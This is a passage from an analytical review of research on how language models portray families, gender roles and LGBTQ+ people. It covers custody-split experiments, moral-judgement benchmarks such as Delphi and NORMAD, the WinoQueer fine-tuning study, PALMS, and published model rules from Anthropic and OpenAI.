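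A larger problem is that the score seems to count only the words on a list specific to each identity. "Clean", "cook" and "laundry" are on the list for women, so a man's to-do list could be full of cleaning without raising his score. The largest gap in the paper, 0.307 for women and 0.043 for men in Indo-Aryan to-do lists, therefore can't be taken at face value. Similarly, the test looked for "happy" among married people and "lonely" among single people, so it can show that a stereotype appeared, but not that divorced people were described as happy less often. Widowed people have no list of their own.

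Rinki and colleagues also asked the model to edit its own outputs. They tried a simple instruction to remove bias and a more detailed one that named marital status, number of children, gender and religion. The table shows the average scores for to-do lists, which improved the most.

| Languages | Original | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dravidian | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
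| Indo-Aryan | 0.177 | No significant change | 0.174 |

The detailed instruction reduced the Dravidian score by a fifth, and both instructions had a significant effect on Dravidian descriptions of hobbies and values. Neither significantly improved the stories in either language family, and neither helped with anything in the Indo-Aryan languages. The authors think this is because norms such as purdah are more deeply embedded in Indo-Aryan text. Another possible explanation is that mT0-xxl was bad at editing. The instructions were in English even when the text was in Urdu, because instructions in the other languages often produced poor results. A lower score also might not be an improvement if, for example, the model achieved it by deleting "happy" from a story about a married couple.

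### Who gets the children?

A model can also judge parents, which could do more damage than an unflattering story. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a Czech divorce to four models and asked what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent. The parents both work full-time, earn similar salaries, and have a daughter and a son. They are called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other. Eve, or Parent 2, took parental leave with both children.

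Each prompt added one of nine facts about one of the parents:

- depression
- heroin use
- heavy drinking
- secret debts
- gaming through the night
- injuring the children
- injuring the other parent
- controlling the children's friendships and messages
- moving the children to Prague without the other parent's consent

The team ran every combination 20 times on each model, for a total of 2,880 runs. They discarded the 13% of responses that gave no usable percentage, which left 2,494.

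The table shows the average share of time each model gave to the parent with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent 2 and Parent 1, in percentage points. It estimates how much the names added to the gap, since everything else about the couple was the same.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Added by the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
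| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% | 0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam. Harašta and colleagues write that she also did better than the neutral parent in every model, but she did slightly worse in Llama 3.3. In Llama, the advantage seems to come from something other than the name, such as the parental leave.

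Claude's gap is the largest, and it comes entirely from the last four facts on the list. For the first five, it gave Adam and Eve each an average of about 36% of the children's time. When Eve had repeatedly injured Adam, it gave her 68%, but it gave Parent 2 only 30% for the same conduct. When she had controlled the children's friendships, it gave her 60%, compared with 38% for Parent 2.

These odd numbers may come from a recording error. If the 68% and 60% were really Adam's shares, Eve's would be 32% and 40%, almost the same as Parent 2's. A script that sometimes stored the wrong parent's percentage would produce this pattern. That is only a guess, and the researchers generally didn't keep the text of successful responses, which would have settled it. Until someone repeats the test, Claude's 15 points are weak evidence that it excuses violent mothers.

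In the scenario about the move to Prague, more than half of the gap between Eve and Adam remained when the parents had no names. Gemini gave Eve 74% after she moved the children and Adam 33% after he did, compared with 65% for Parent 2 and 42% for Parent 1. The remaining gap may reflect the fact that Parent 2 had stayed at home with the children, or Gemini may have inferred from this that Parent 2 was the mother. A version in which Adam took the parental leave would help separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

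The sample is also smaller than 2,494 responses suggests. Twenty runs of one prompt show how much a model's answer varies, but they all concern the same divorce. The parents were always named Adam and Eve, which are not ordinary names, and Adam always came first. The paper reports averages and standard deviations but no significance tests, and its authors call the results preliminary. The results support the claim that some models treated this mother more leniently than this father, but they don't show how the models would treat other parents. The test did not include two divorcing fathers.

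An earlier study, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar pattern when models judged disagreements between partners about household and family matters. The models favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, and men least, in both traditional and egalitarian couples.

Courts don't provide a neutral standard either. Czech law makes no distinction between mothers and fathers, but mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that favours Eve might be predicting what a Czech judge would do. But the prompt asked how much time the children should spend with each parent, and a father who reads the answer as legal advice might give up on a case he could win.

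### Single, adoptive and step-parents

Very few tests cover other kinds of parent. *Bias Neutralization Framework* (2024) compares GPT-3.5 with a model called Latimer on prompts whose topics include childcare for single parents, the work of single fathers, and LGBTQ+ parents' difficulties with adoption. On a prompt about how media and literature portray single parenthood, Latimer scored 1.04 on the paper's bias index and GPT-3.5 scored 0.88. One prompt can't show how either model treats single parents. Most of these prompts also ask about "challenges", so a model that described many hardships would only be following instructions.

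*KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of a multiple-choice bias test called BBQ, added family structure as one of its 12 categories. It is the closest thing to a standard test of prejudice about family types, but a good score might now be weak evidence that a model is free of that prejudice. Le Jeune and colleagues note that a recent Claude Opus model scored 99.7% on the original BBQ, while every model they tested still produced harmful stereotypes in stories. For example, a model can choose "not enough information" in a quiz about a divorced mother and still make the divorced characters in its stories unemployed.

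There seems to be no test of how models portray adoptive parents and step-parents. The three-way comparison in *QueerGen* would be easy to adapt. A tester could ask for separate stories about a boy and his mother, biological mother, adoptive mother or stepmother, and count how often the plot depends on how they are related. The biological mother would be included for the same reason as the straight neighbour, because a story that mentions biology is likely to use it in the plot.

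## Who decides whether an answer about family is acceptable?

When Weidinger and colleagues called for "benchmarks of 'acceptability'" in 2021, researchers had already started building them for everyday behaviour. These benchmarks give a good idea of what a score for a definition of family would measure, though they don't score such definitions themselves.

They nearly all work in the same way. Researchers write down an action, such as introducing a boyfriend to one's grandmother, and ask several people to label it, for instance as expected, tolerated or taboo. They combine these labels into one, usually by majority vote, and then ask a model to label the same action. The model's score is its rate of agreement with the people:

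agreement = actions the model labels as the people did / all actions

A high score means that the model predicts those particular people's judgments well, not that the judgments were right or that anyone else would share them.

A majority vote also hides disagreement. If 60% of a population think an action is fine and 40% think it is wrong, the chance that at least two of three labellers call it fine is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The minority's view becomes the benchmark's label the other 35% of the time, so a model that always gave the majority view would score only about 65% on such actions. With 51 labellers the majority view wins about 93% of the time, but the benchmark then gives almost no weight to what the other 40% of the population think.

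### Social Chemistry and Delphi

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the collection of judgements behind much of the later work. Its 104,000 one-sentence situations come from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short everyday stories. Paid workers wrote one to five rules of thumb about each situation, 292,000 in total. For example, one person on Reddit wanted to withdraw a friend's wedding invitation, and a worker wrote that doing so is "tacky".

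Workers then rated how good or bad the action was according to each rule, from −2 to 2, even if they disagreed with the rule. They also labelled what share of people would probably agree with it, from under 1% to over 90%. This agreement label is one worker's guess about other people's opinions, not a poll result.

Of the 137 workers, 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Only 35% were married and 63% had no children, so at most about a third could have had the kind of family that the 2021 definition describes. Users of the public dataset can't check how this affected the labels, because it leaves out who made them. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the gender, age and income of the people who labelled 400 of the rules, with 50 people labelling each rule. Forbes and colleagues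 had already analysed the same 400 rules and found that women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-voting states expected slightly more agreement from others.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, including those from Social Chemistry. Users could type in almost any action and get a verdict such as "It's rude". Delphi matched people's labels on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

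Delphi's answers about gay people suggest that little can be concluded from this score. The team tested whether Delphi agreed that 213 groups of people have 38 rights based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including the rights to marry and to start a family. Delphi disagreed in 1.3% of cases overall, but never for groups defined by sexual orientation, such as gay people and lesbians. Yet according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi's public demo called being straight "more morally acceptable than being gay". That answer came from a feature for comparing two statements, which the developers seem to have switched off afterwards.

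Both results could accurately predict the judgements of the people Delphi learned from, since someone can support a right to marry and still think less of gay people. The rights test was also easy to pass, because "gay people have the right to marry" doesn't specify whom they may marry. According to Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, Delphi's developers acknowledged that it probably reflected majority groups in the US, including heterosexual people.

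### Prediction or verdict?

Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of what people think, and said they were not telling anyone how to behave. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that a system is no longer just descriptive once it tells a user that an action is wrong. They also argued that an average of people's opinions can't replace ethics, because moral views change through debate and dissent. For example, a model trained on average opinion before same-sex marriage became legal would have reproduced the majority's view and contradicted the people trying to change the law.

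In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which publishes each country's moral opinions without endorsing them. They opposed using Delphi for real decisions but accepted that people might treat it as an authority anyway. The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi had given a country, year and percentage with each verdict, as a survey does, instead of just printing "It's wrong". A chatbot's answer about family can likewise report that "most people in this survey thought a family needs children" or make the different claim that "a family needs children".

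Talat and colleagues also found that Delphi's examples mixed moral judgements with medical advice and religious rules, so it answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you're Mormon. A family question such as "Can two women marry?" could be about the law, a church's teaching or the speaker's own morals, and the label "acceptable" doesn't show which one the labeller had in mind.

Jiang and colleagues didn't think that opinion alone was enough either. They followed the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theory to work "from both ends", using principles of equality to correct common opinion and common opinion to test the principles. Their rights test tried to do the first of these. They admitted that it excludes some people's views, such as support for slavery, which the Universal Declaration prohibits.

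### Whose judgements the labels match

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked online volunteers around the world to judge 300 of the Social Chemistry situations, chosen partly because people were likely to disagree about them. The 612 participants gave 11,294 labels. For each group of participants, the team averaged the labels for each situation and correlated these averages with the judgements of the original dataset, Delphi and GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of judgements rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

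| Where participants had lived longest | Labels | Social Chemistry | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries, such as Japan | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The dataset also matched people with a college education (a correlation of 0.74), people in their twenties (0.74) and white people (0.73) especially well. The correlation was only 0.56 for people who had not reached high school. Across this task and a second one on hate speech, non-binary people and people whose first language wasn't English were among the groups it matched least.

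Some of the gap between regions probably comes from the number of labels. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 labels per situation, and African-Islamic countries supplied about one. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than a single opinion, and noise lowers a correlation. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k labels is

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

where α measures how well individual labellers agree. For English-speaking countries α was 0.51, which gives a reliability of 0.97 for 28 labels and 0.51 for one. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so with one label per situation the 0.76 would have dropped to about 0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97), or 0.55. That is almost exactly the figure for African-Islamic countries.

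The low figures for African-Islamic countries and Latin America are therefore weak evidence that people there disagree with the dataset. The high figure for Confucian countries is more impressive because it comes from fewer than two labels per situation. The most reliable gap is between native English speakers (0.76) and everyone else (0.62), because the second group still supplied about seven labels per situation.

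One of the situations was "questioning your sexual orientation". Participants aged 10 to 20 rated it as good on average, while those in their thirties and forties rated it as okay. A model could therefore score differently against each group's ratings, even if neither group is wrong. If a similar test asked whether two fathers and their son are a family, the answer counted as correct could also depend on the annotators' ages.

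### What changes when the prompt names a country

One response is to drop a single standard and ask the model to judge by the norms of a particular place. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he liked the food. According to the team's source, this is rude in Egypt, where leaving a little shows that the host provided plenty. The stories never mention the country, so the prompt has to supply it.

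The best models were right 51–56% of the time when the prompt named only the country, and 59–63% when it added a general value, such as appreciation for the host. When the prompt stated the specific rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6%, the other models scored lower, and people scored 95.6%. GPT-4 had written the stories, which may have helped it. These models are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

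Each story could be answered yes, no, or neutral, where neutral meant that the behaviour neither followed nor broke a norm. Neutral stories were the hardest for the models. Even when given the rule, the best models averaged only 42% on them, compared with 98% for people. Random guessing would give about 33%.

*NORMAD* covers eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners, not marriage or children. But this weakness could matter more for families than for table manners, because many families belong in the neutral category. In Britain, an unmarried couple with a baby is neither following a rule nor breaking one. A model that sorts everything into approved or forbidden would misclassify that couple.

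Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) dealt more directly with family life in *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* They collected 1,699 social norms from Iran, and three Iranian annotators labelled each one as expected, normal (tolerated but not necessarily preferred) or taboo. For example, a Muslim woman marrying for the first time is expected to get her father's consent. They then tested six models with and without the words "in Iran" in the prompt.

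The next table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the two measures from the film-dialogue test. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Expected | Normal | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm in English | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Norm in English, Iran named | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Norm in Farsi | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Norm in Farsi, Iran named | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

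Naming Iran helped GPT-4o recognise taboos in English but made almost no difference in Farsi, likely because the language already indicated which country the norm came from. If so, a user's language alone can change which standard a model applies, even if the user hasn't asked for a local answer and lives somewhere else.

No model scored above 0.44 on normal behaviour in any version, and several scored close to zero. The annotators also agreed less about this category, reaching 0.38 compared with 0.76 for taboos, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the models' failure therefore probably comes from a vague label.

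The question in the paper's title also shows a problem with scoring by local agreement. The team asked GPT-4o, in Farsi, whether a user could introduce her boyfriend to her grandmother. GPT-4o said yes, but advised her to consider how her grandmother would react and to make sure both of them would be comfortable. Saffari and colleagues count this as a mistake because introducing an unmarried partner to the family is taboo in Iran. The answer is wrong about Iranian custom and should have mentioned the taboo, but it is sensible advice for a woman who may know her grandmother better than three annotators do.

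Those annotators were two men and a woman, all Muslim university students living abroad, and the paper reports that the men labelled differently from the woman. With majority voting, the two men could outvote the woman on what is taboo for women. GPT-4o was marked wrong for labelling it "expected" that a wife travels abroad without her husband's permission, but some Iranian women would probably disagree with the official answer.

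### What changes when the user names a faith

In *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) looked at how a model's stance shifts with the user's background. In February 2024 they sent eight hostile statements to ChatGPT 3.5 and to Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. The two about family were "gay people should not marry" and "gay people should not adopt children". They sent each statement by itself and with each of four introductions, in which the user lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, was an Orthodox Christian or was a conservative Muslim. They repeated each version ten times on each chatbot, which gave 800 replies.

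They measured what share of the words in the replies explicitly supported LGBTQ+ people in the chatbot's own voice. These shares can be misleading because Bard wrote much longer replies when it had information about the user. The table therefore also gives the average number of supportive words per reply, calculated from the published shares and totals.

| User's background | ChatGPT 3.5: share | Words per reply | Bard: share | Words per reply |
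|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 14% | 24 | 54% | 71 |
| Lives in Russia | 11% | 18 | 54% | 121 |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 15 | 53% | 98 |
| Orthodox Christian | 8% | 13 | 28% | 62 |
| Conservative Muslim | 8% | 13 | 28% | 47 |

ChatGPT became less supportive however users introduced themselves. Bard defended gay people at greater length when the user said they lived in Russia or Saudi Arabia, but became less supportive when the user mentioned a religion. For the Orthodox Christian, the number of supportive words fell much less than their share of the answer, because Bard mostly added information about the religion. Neither chatbot responded by attacking gay people, and explicit agreement with the hostile statement stayed below 2% of the words.

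About 20% of Bard's words to users without a stated background defended gay people on grounds such as equal rights, dignity and the harm of discrimination, compared with 4% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT more often wrote that opinions differ between cultures and that people should respect them all. It gave similar advice in response to statements that supported LGBTQ+ rights, so this may have been a stock phrase that developers had trained it to use.

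The study doesn't give separate results for marriage and adoption. Its users stated a hostile opinion instead of asking a question, so someone who says "I'm an Orthodox Christian, what is a family?" might get a different kind of reply. Both chatbots are long out of date. The study is still the best evidence that a model can apply a different standard to the same statement because of one clause about who is asking.

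### Human rights and local norms

Vicsek and colleagues argue that chatbots should respect cultural beliefs only when this doesn't lead to human rights violations. A model that defers to every culture, they say, has no grounds for objecting when a culture harms a minority. They add that people often talk about a culture as if everyone in it agreed, when coercion and propaganda may have produced much of the apparent agreement. They also worry that companies will favour deference because users like chatbots that agree with them.

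The usual objection is that human rights are themselves a Western standard. Vicsek and colleagues respond by citing the human rights scholar Jack Donnelly, who traces these rights to modern markets and bureaucratic states rather than to anything deep in Western culture. They concede that Western governments have used human rights for political ends, but think this is a reason to criticise those governments, not to drop the standard.

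Rao and colleagues argue that models should adapt to users' cultures. A model that applies one country's habits everywhere gives other users worse service and may alienate them. People who move between cultures learn to adjust, and a good assistant could do the same. Rao and colleagues want the adjustment to follow preferences that users provide, with the option to refuse it, because users might find uninvited mimicry manipulative. They also warn that a highly adaptable model could reinforce divisions between hostile groups.

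OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar position in a January 2024 interview that Vicsek and colleagues quote. He ruled out a model that would endorse killing gay people, but said there were "probably other things that I don't personally agree with" that a model should be able to say about gay people for a different culture.

Separating facts from endorsement resolves much of this disagreement. A woman in Riyadh who asks how to marry her girlfriend needs to know the relevant Saudi law and how dangerous the question could be for her. Both sides would want the model to include this, but they disagree about whether it should also speak less favourably of her relationship because of where she lives. Her country is a poor guide even on the adapters' own terms, because it indicates only the majority's opinion, and she has already made clear that hers is different.

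But human rights law doesn't settle every question about family. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration gives "men and women of full age" the right to marry and found a family, and people still dispute whether this covers marriage between two men. Jiang and colleagues avoided the issue by replacing "men and women" with the name of each group. The human-rights standard gives a model strong grounds not to tell two fathers that they are unfit to raise their son, but weaker grounds for choosing one definition of "family" over another.

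### Four answers to one question

A small example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose a user in the US asks "What is a family?" and a tester has four answers to score:

- **Narrow:** a man and a woman who get married and have children.
- **List:** married or unmarried couples with or without children, single parents, two mothers or two fathers, and other relatives who live together.
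- **Law and tradition:** the Census Bureau counts people who live together and are related by birth, marriage or adoption, while some religions reserve the word for a married man and woman with their children.
- **Refusal:** people disagree about this, so the model won't give a definition.

The agreement figures in the next table are invented. They represent the percentage of people in a traditional town and a liberal town who would call each answer acceptable. The 28% for the narrow answer is the first section's rough estimate for married parents with children under 18 at home.

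| Answer | Traditional town | Liberal town | American families it fits | Denies any group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 25 | 28% | Yes |
| List | 30 | 85 | All | No |
| Law and tradition | 65 | 70 | All that the Census Bureau counts | It reports definitions that do |
| Refusal | 20 | 15 | None, as it defines nothing | No |

The narrow answer ranks first in the traditional town and third in the liberal one. The list and the official definition rank highest on descriptive accuracy, and the refusal ranks last. If the only criterion is whether an answer denies anyone's family, the refusal ties with the list for first, although it is the least useful of the four answers.

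A tester could try to combine the standards. Give each answer 100 points if it denies no group and 0 if it denies one, and let w be the weight on local agreement:

score = w × agreement + (1 − w) × points for denying nobody

In the traditional town, the narrow answer gets 80w and the list gets 30w + 100(1 − w), so the narrow answer scores higher only if w is above two thirds. In the liberal town, it never scores higher. Whoever picks w therefore decides which answer wins in the traditional town, even though the formula looks objective.

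The score for the answer by law and tradition depends on whether reporting a religion's definition counts as denying anyone, which is harder to put into a number. With equal weights in the traditional town, the list scores 65, the refusal 60 and the narrow answer 40. The answer by law and tradition comes first with 82.5 if reporting the definition doesn't count as denying anyone, and last with 32.5 if it does. A benchmark would need a rule about this before anyone scored any answers, and people on different sides of the public dispute would write different rules.

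### The public dispute

In June 2026, GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns for better portrayals of LGBTQ people in the media, published its first report on AI, *Build for Everyone*, a framework for developers and for companies that put models into products. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*, the framework tells them to fix biased foundations, avoid automating discrimination, keep humans in charge, respect privacy and work with civil society. Its examples of harm include Meta's Llama 4, which recommended conversion "therapy", and moderation systems that removed legitimate LGBTQ content.

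GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes in the report that "neutrality is no longer an option" and warns that models can threaten people's health, safety and civil rights when they treat LGBTQ lives as fringe. Her argument is convincing for conversion therapy, where a balanced-sounding answer could lead someone to a harmful treatment. It is less clear what her argument requires when a user asks "What is a family?" A model could mention two mothers as an ordinary example and still tell the user that some religions disagree.

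Conservative critics see this kind of framework as a demand for special treatment. In the WorldNetDaily headline *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*, Segrest (2026) accuses campaigners of wanting AI systems to suppress one side's speech and protect the other's. The accusation has some force against a moderation rule that removes a religious statement about marriage as hateful, but much less against a chatbot that includes two mothers in a list, because the list doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

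The Catechism of the Catholic Church teaches that "a man and a woman united in marriage, together with their children" form a family, which is almost word for word the answer that Weidinger and colleagues chose as their example of harm. A Catholic who accepts this teaching could reasonably object that the inclusive list isn't neutral, because it treats as equal arrangements that the Church ranks differently. A defender of the list could reply that it describes how people use the word and leaves the moral ranking to the reader. That reply is stronger if the model's answer includes this explanation, and if the model gives the Catholic definition accurately when asked.

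In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which federal agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, and gives "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into agency contracts.

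The order covers what the federal government buys, not what companies offer to the public. It also allows ideological judgements that the user's prompt asks for, so a teacher at a school on a military base could presumably still request a story about two fathers. The order is harder to apply when a developer deliberately raises the share of same-sex couples in stories whose prompts don't specify the couple. An official might call this manipulating representation even if the developer considers it correcting an omission. The census comparisons earlier in this report wouldn't settle the argument, since the two could disagree about which population to use.

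Russia goes much further and writes traditional family values into law. Since 2020 its constitution has required the state to protect marriage as a union of a man and a woman, and a 2022 law bans "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations aimed at people of any age, including online. A chatbot that told Russian users that two mothers and their daughter are an ordinary family might break this law, while one that described only families with a mother and a father would not.

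A company that serves both countries can't satisfy everyone with one answer. It could give Russian users the narrow definition and other users the list, but that is the kind of adaptation Vicsek and colleagues warn about, and it would fail a lesbian mother in Moscow. It could also withdraw from Russia or refuse the question there. Companies set much of the standard themselves through written rules for their models, which the next section covers. Those rules have to work for users whose governments want opposite things.

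## What changes a model's answers about family?

A developer who wants broader answers can train a model on more text or on example answers, write rules for it, change its instructions, or choose among its outputs. Researchers have tested several of these methods, some with large effects, but none of the tests below compared a model's answers to "What is a family?" before and after the change, so they are only indirect evidence about answers on family.

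### More text about LGBTQ+ people

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 16 models on news and tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. To see whether this helped, they built a test from stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people said had harmed them.

WinoQueer is a set of 45,540 sentence pairs based on a survey of 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults. The researchers drew 182 short statements from the replies, such as that a person is sinful or is faking their identity. One theme was that gay people have family issues. The researchers combined the statements with 11 sentence patterns, 60 first names, three sets of pronouns and words for nine identity groups. They then paired each sentence with a copy about a straight or cisgender person, as in "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

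The test compares how probable a model makes each sentence. It counts only the words that the two sentences share, here "people are sinful", because the identity words themselves differ in how common they are:

score(S) = Σ log P(u | context)

The sum runs over every shared word u. For a model that fills in blanks, the context is the whole rest of the sentence. For a model that writes from left to right, it is only the words before u. The bias score is then

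bias score = 100 × pairs where the LGBTQ+ sentence scores higher / all pairs

A score of 50 is neutral, and anything higher means the model usually ties the stereotype to LGBTQ+ people. A model with a neutral score can still be insulting, since one that made both insults equally probable would score about 50.

All 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested scored above 50, from 55.93 for one version of ALBERT to 97.86 for the smallest GPT-2. These models date from 2022 or earlier. The team then gave 16 of them one pass through either 118,894 American news articles or 4.3 million tweets. The news reduced the average score by 8.07 points and the tweets by 12.60. (The paper gives the starting average as 70.61, but its scores for the 16 models average 76.3.)

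Those averages hide a big difference between types of model, which the next table shows. The figures are averages of the published scores.

| Type of model | Before | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in blanks (9 models) | 67.1 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| BART, a mixed design (2 models) | 73.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |
| Writes the next word (5 models) | 93.9 | 90.9 | 87.0 |

The tweets brought the first group's average almost to neutral, though three of its nine models ended up well below 50. The models in the last row matter more here because, like chatbots, they write one word after another. They remained heavily biased, and the news made two of them slightly worse.

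Felkner and colleagues conclude that text by members of a community works better than text about them. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. They chose the tweets by topic, using hashtags and anti-trans bill numbers, so some of the writers may not have been LGBTQ+. They also didn't train any models on unrelated tweets for comparison. The test sentences are short and blunt, more like tweets than news articles, which might explain some of the extra improvement.

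Both kinds of text helped least with stereotypes about smaller groups, including non-binary and asexual people, and the tweets slightly raised the average bias score for non-binary people.

None of the pairs tests how a model defines a family, so a model could score exactly 50 and still answer that a family is a married man and woman with children. The survey method would work well for questions about family, though. Researchers could ask single parents, stepparents and people without children which assumptions have hurt them, then pair a sentence such as "She isn't his real parent because she is his stepmother" with the same sentence about his biological mother.

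### Eighty answers written to stated values

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used a far smaller training set of only 80 questions and answers. They did the work at OpenAI on versions of GPT-3, in these steps:

1. Choose sensitive topics. They settled on eight, including relationships and injustice.
2. Write down the position that the model should take on each topic.
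3. Write questions. Seventy covered general subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly.
4. Have a professional writer answer them in 40 to 340 words, in line with the positions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the answers, test it on new questions, and add examples where it still does badly.

Solaiman and Dennison's position on relationships, which covers family, romance and friendship, is close to a rule against narrow defaults. The position is to oppose non-consensual acts and violations of trust, and otherwise to support whatever standards the people in a relationship agree on. They argue that promoting a single standard "risks reinforcing unhealthy, unattainable, or imperialist ideals". But the position covers how people in a relationship treat each other and doesn't define who counts as a family.

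One training question was "How do I know if my spouse is cheating on me?" The answer suggests that the couple first agree on what cheating means. It calls the spouse a "significant other" and a "partner", so the model was also trained on advice that leaves the spouse's gender open.

Each model answered five new questions per topic three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position, without knowing which model had written it. For the largest model, the average rating on relationships rose from 3.04 to 4.23. This gain of 1.19 is slightly larger than the average gain of 1.04 across the eight topics, but it is based on only 15 answers from each version of the model.

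The five relationship questions were about when to propose, how to end a friendship, whether a husband is lying, whether to side with a mother or a girlfriend, and why people are friends with their parents. In the published answers to the first question, the original model's answer was mostly about saving for a ring, while the fine-tuned model's answer was that there is no right time. The second answer was broader about when people marry, but neither assumed the partner's gender, so the training had no such assumption to remove.

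The test questions on injustice included "Should two men be allowed to marry?" The average rating for injustice rose from 2.79 to 3.87, but the paper has no separate result for this question.

Solaiman and Dennison also looked at which descriptive word each model used most often for women and men. For women, the largest original model's top word was "Mom", and the fine-tuned version's was "Lady". The values probably didn't cause this apparent weakening of the link between women and motherhood, because another copy trained on 100 unrelated passages from books and Wikipedia also had "Lady" as its top word. Oddly, the fine-tuned model's top word for Muslims became "Heterosexual".

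The training seemed to carry over to new subjects, which is the method's main attraction. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match among the training questions. Scores on 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge changed by about two points at most. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training carried over because the model drew on suitable text from its first round of training. If so, a few training answers would help less with kinds of family that the original text rarely described. They make a similar point about under-represented cultures.

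They also note that the method could support nearly any position, so a developer could use it to teach the Catechism's definition of a family as easily as an inclusive list of families. GPT-3 was a plain text predictor, and an assistant that has already had extensive post-training might change less when trained on 80 more answers.

### Rules that companies write for their models

The positions in PALMS fit on two pages, but companies now publish much longer documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, apart from some specialised ones. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it can affect answers in much the same way as the PALMS positions did.

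According to Lawfare, the constitution prescribes professional reticence on contested political and social questions. A model that follows this would normally keep its opinion on same-sex marriage to itself, as a doctor or civil servant might. But reticence doesn't settle how to answer "What is a family?" Calling two mothers and their daughter a family would seem neutral to someone who regards them as an ordinary one, but would seem like taking a side to someone who thinks the word belongs to married men and women.

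Lawfare also criticises the document for leaving Claude to weigh competing values with little guidance, and for drawing those values, such as individual privacy, wellbeing and self-determination, from Western, educated and rich societies. In family advice, an adult's freedom to choose can conflict with duties to relatives, for instance when parents oppose a marriage. A model could define family inclusively and still give advice that assumes the individual's choice comes first.

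OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised many times. The most relevant principle here is "Seek the truth together". As OpenAI summarised it in a February 2025 post, a model should default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda, but be willing to explore any perspective. It should also work to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". This seems to favour asking over guessing when a user mentions a spouse and the advice depends on the spouse's sex.

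The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI describes the defaults as helpful in many cases but not right for everyone. If the definition of a family is one of these defaults, a church could build an app that uses its own definition, and a teacher could ask for stories about two fathers. The default would then matter most for people who never think to change it.

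OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision of August 18, 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The change could help models answer questions such as "Why do children with two mothers do worse at school?", which assumes something researchers can check. "Why aren't two mothers a real family?" is harder because its premise is partly a moral view, and a rule about unsupported facts doesn't determine whether a model should challenge it.

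OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that public rules let people understand why an AI system treats them as it does and raise concerns about fairness. This is an advantage over PALMS-style training on private answers, because a lesbian mother who gets a narrow answer can point to a published principle and argue that the model broke it.

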